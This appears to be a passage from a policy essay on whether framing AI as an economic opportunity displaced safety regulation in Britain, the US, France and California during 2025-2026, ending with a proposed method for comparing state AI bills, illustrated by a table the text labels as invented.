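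Opportunity did not fully displace safety in Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published in January 2025. Its author, Matt Clifford, was a technology investor who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit. His 50 recommendations included "growth zones" for data centres, a twentyfold increase in public computing power for AI research by 2030, and annual reports from regulators on how they had helped AI-driven growth. He also recommended that the government keep supporting and expanding the AI Safety Institute, the body it had set up in 2023 to test frontier models.

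A month later, and three days after Vance's speech, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and other crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This was a loss for people concerned about bias, but people worried about existential catastrophe lost much less than the new name suggested, because the institute kept studying whether humans could lose control of AI. In July 2025 it launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research.

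Funding also continued. The UK government's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions £200 million from the last Spending Review and another £500 million from the latest Budget. It is unclear how much of this is for testing AI, because the £500 million also covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but it introduced no bill in 2025. In February of that year, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration and partly because they feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In December 2026 the government still planned to seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated bill, according to Business Quarter's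 *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The institute's change of name made British policy look as if it was in retreat, although the institute's budget grew. Britain lacked the most important safeguard, a duty on developers, both before and after the renaming, and this gap was not visible from either the name or the budget.

### The return of risk in late 2026

On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted another meeting in Paris, this time about the dangers of AI. Governments and companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. According to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day, and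 the Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer listed.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) still says a lot about opportunity, describing AI as an unprecedented driver of progress and aiming to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". One reason it gives for independent testing is that trust will lead more people to use AI. But its commitments are much more specific than those made in New Delhi nine months earlier. Developers promised to build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and everyone agreed to share information about serious incidents.

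Conditions weaken the declaration's commitments. Developers will support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Signatories will comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which means little in a country whose authorities haven't set any. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported criticism from the French group CeSIA that the declaration is too weak, and noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. The US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Google and Meta had accepted the Seoul commitments, which did include thresholds.

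Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks. He suggested that countries start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips and more investment in the Global South, so that poorer countries would benefit too.

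This combination of safety and access resembles the bargain behind the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But as Xinhua describes them, the Barbados proposals don't require a country to accept any safety rule in return for chips.

On 24 November, Guterres gave a different argument for linking the two. He told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). If he is right, a company that wants people to use its AI has a reason to accept oversight. But as with American aviation, this incentive works less well for rare catastrophes.

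Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further on control than either declaration. On 30 November he said that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and that nations should agree that humans must always keep control of it. He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four parts. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check their work. And the public should be confident that AI is a force for good, "built for science and medicine" and out of the hands of bad actors.

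The fourth part is a modest example of the kind of goal that advocates of existential hope recommend. It is also the hardest to turn into a rule, because an inspector can't check whether AI is a force for good in the way they can check whether a developer reported an incident on time. The government could make the goal more specific, for example by reserving public computing power for medical research that passes safety checks.

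Few of these plans place a duty on anyone yet. The new legal duties in Burnham's announcement come from a cyber security bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties would fall mainly on likely victims, such as hospitals and water companies, rather than on the developers of frontier models. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee tasked with both unlocking AI's opportunities and managing it safely.

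The American bills would create stronger duties if they passed. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals before Congress. Each would create a frontier AI regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. It has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

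The Commerce Department's main job is to promote American business, so Congress would have to write the regulator's independence into law to avoid the conflict of interest that the Atomic Energy Commission had.

### Safeguards that came with promises of benefits

Opportunity language helped a safeguard pass only if the safeguard would have failed, or been weaker, without it. The Seoul summit is a plausible example. Companies that planned to make a great deal of money from AI agreed there to set risk thresholds, which ministers described as a way to secure AI's benefits. But the commitments were voluntary and several companies already had similar policies, so they might have agreed anyway.

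California offers a better comparison because the same governor considered two AI safety bills a year apart. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic dangers and be able to shut them down, and would have let the attorney general sue over serious harm. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, protects whistleblowers, and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. Newsom presented the new law as proof that California could protect people while its AI industry kept thriving.

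There is little evidence that opportunity language got the second bill passed, though it may have made the law easier to defend. Both bills included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to give researchers and small companies access to AI, so the promise of wider benefits was there when Newsom vetoed the first and when he signed the second. The main differences were the burden on companies and the advice of an expert group that Newsom had set up between the two decisions.

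The clearest replacement came in the United States, where the government dropped a reporting duty in the name of innovation. In another, the European Commission announced on the day Vance spoke that it would withdraw a proposed directive to help people harmed by AI claim compensation. The official reason was that no agreement was in sight, but the withdrawal was part of a programme to simplify rules and make European companies more competitive. Vance's speech can't have caused the withdrawal, since the Commission had prepared the programme beforehand.

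Arguments for AI's opportunities sometimes fail. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on states enforcing most of their AI laws, which supporters said would protect innovation from differing state rules. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Many senators who opposed it wanted to protect children or musicians rather than prevent catastrophes, so the vote is better evidence that the innovation argument has limits than that senators support existential risk reduction.

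### What changed policy

The change in US AI policy owes more to the 2024 election than to the framing of AI as an opportunity. The Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI and did so after they won. They presented the promise as support for innovation, which may have won over some voters or donors. But AI was a minor issue in the election, and a party that disliked regulation in general would probably have repealed the order however it framed the promise.

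This explanation fits Britain less well because Labour has governed since 2024. The same party promised a binding law, published an opportunities plan, put off the law, and then called for humans to keep control of AI. Its change of leader in 2026 may have mattered. If the Guardian's report is right, pressure from Washington and the wish to attract investment seem more likely to have delayed the law than the title of Clifford's plan. Both reasons fit the earlier argument about who gains from promised benefits.

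New capabilities probably did most to bring back the language of risk. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted Burnham as saying that self-improving AI had come "a lot closer in recent months". The day before his speech, the heads of the AI Security Institute wrote to warn him that nobody has a reliable way to make a model do what its developers intend. Their letter also included a measure of how much AI research AI now does, reported in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI valued its research agents' September usage at about twice its human researchers' pay, excluding shares.

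Attackers had also recently hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits system, and Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that they had used AI. He had already said in September that he would seek a global agreement through the G20, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, so neither the letter nor the attack can explain why he wanted one. They may explain why he was talking about a "dangerous tipping point" by the end of November.

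Capabilities can't fully explain how governments have responded either, because they all face the same models and have reacted differently. In September, Trump also responded to the pressure by bringing executives together to sign an agreement, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as focused mainly on self-regulation. The article also notes that the industry is split, with executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX urging a slowdown and the heads of Nvidia and Meta opposing one. More capable AI seems to make some response necessary, while political parties and companies influence what that response is.

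The best case for an independent effect of framing is what happened to the Seoul thresholds. Governments had set themselves a deadline, but the next summit took up a broader subject, its organisers had other things to negotiate, and the deadline passed. An agenda determines which officials attend and what they prepare, so a change of theme could end a proposal without anyone arguing against it. This would be displacement in the strict sense, but it would be hard to distinguish from France wanting the thresholds to lapse for commercial reasons and choosing the theme to suit.

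The opportunity framing is very unlikely to have worked by changing public opinion, since promises of benefits had little effect on support for AI rules in the experiments. Any effect it has is probably on officials and legislators, whom researchers have studied much less.

### What a sound comparison would need

Four summits and a few national plans are too few to separate these causes. Researchers could learn more from the hundreds of AI bills that American state legislators introduce every year, if they compared similar ones. The invented figures below show how many of 100 bills require safety testing. Half of the bills stress AI's opportunities.

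| Sponsor | Bills that stress opportunity | Other bills |
|---|---|---|
| Party that dislikes regulation | 4 of 40 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Party that favours regulation | 6 of 10 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| All bills | 10 of 50 (20%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

Within each party, bills that stress opportunity are as likely to require testing as bills that don't. They are much less likely to in the bottom row, which combines the parties, because the party that dislikes regulation talks about opportunity more often. That difference can look like strong evidence of displacement. Comparing only Vance's speech with the Bletchley Declaration has the same problem, since it doesn't separate the effect of stressing opportunity from existing attitudes to regulation.

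Researchers would also have to include bills that failed, to see whether hopeful wording helps a safeguard survive. They should score legal duties, budgets and staff separately, because Britain in 2025 could count as a success or a failure depending on which they picked. The people who score the duties shouldn't see the preamble, which contains most of the hopeful language. The follow-up should last several years, because the renamed British institute looked different in November 2026 than it did the week it dropped "Safety" from its name.

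A bill's final text could mislead researchers about whether hopeful wording weakens testing requirements. Suppose a sponsor proposes strict testing, companies object to the cost, and the sponsor weakens the tests and adds a passage about curing diseases to win back votes. The final bill would have hopeful wording and weak tests, but the wording may have kept the remaining tests from being cut. To find out, researchers would have to check successive drafts to see whether the tests became weaker before or after the promises appeared.
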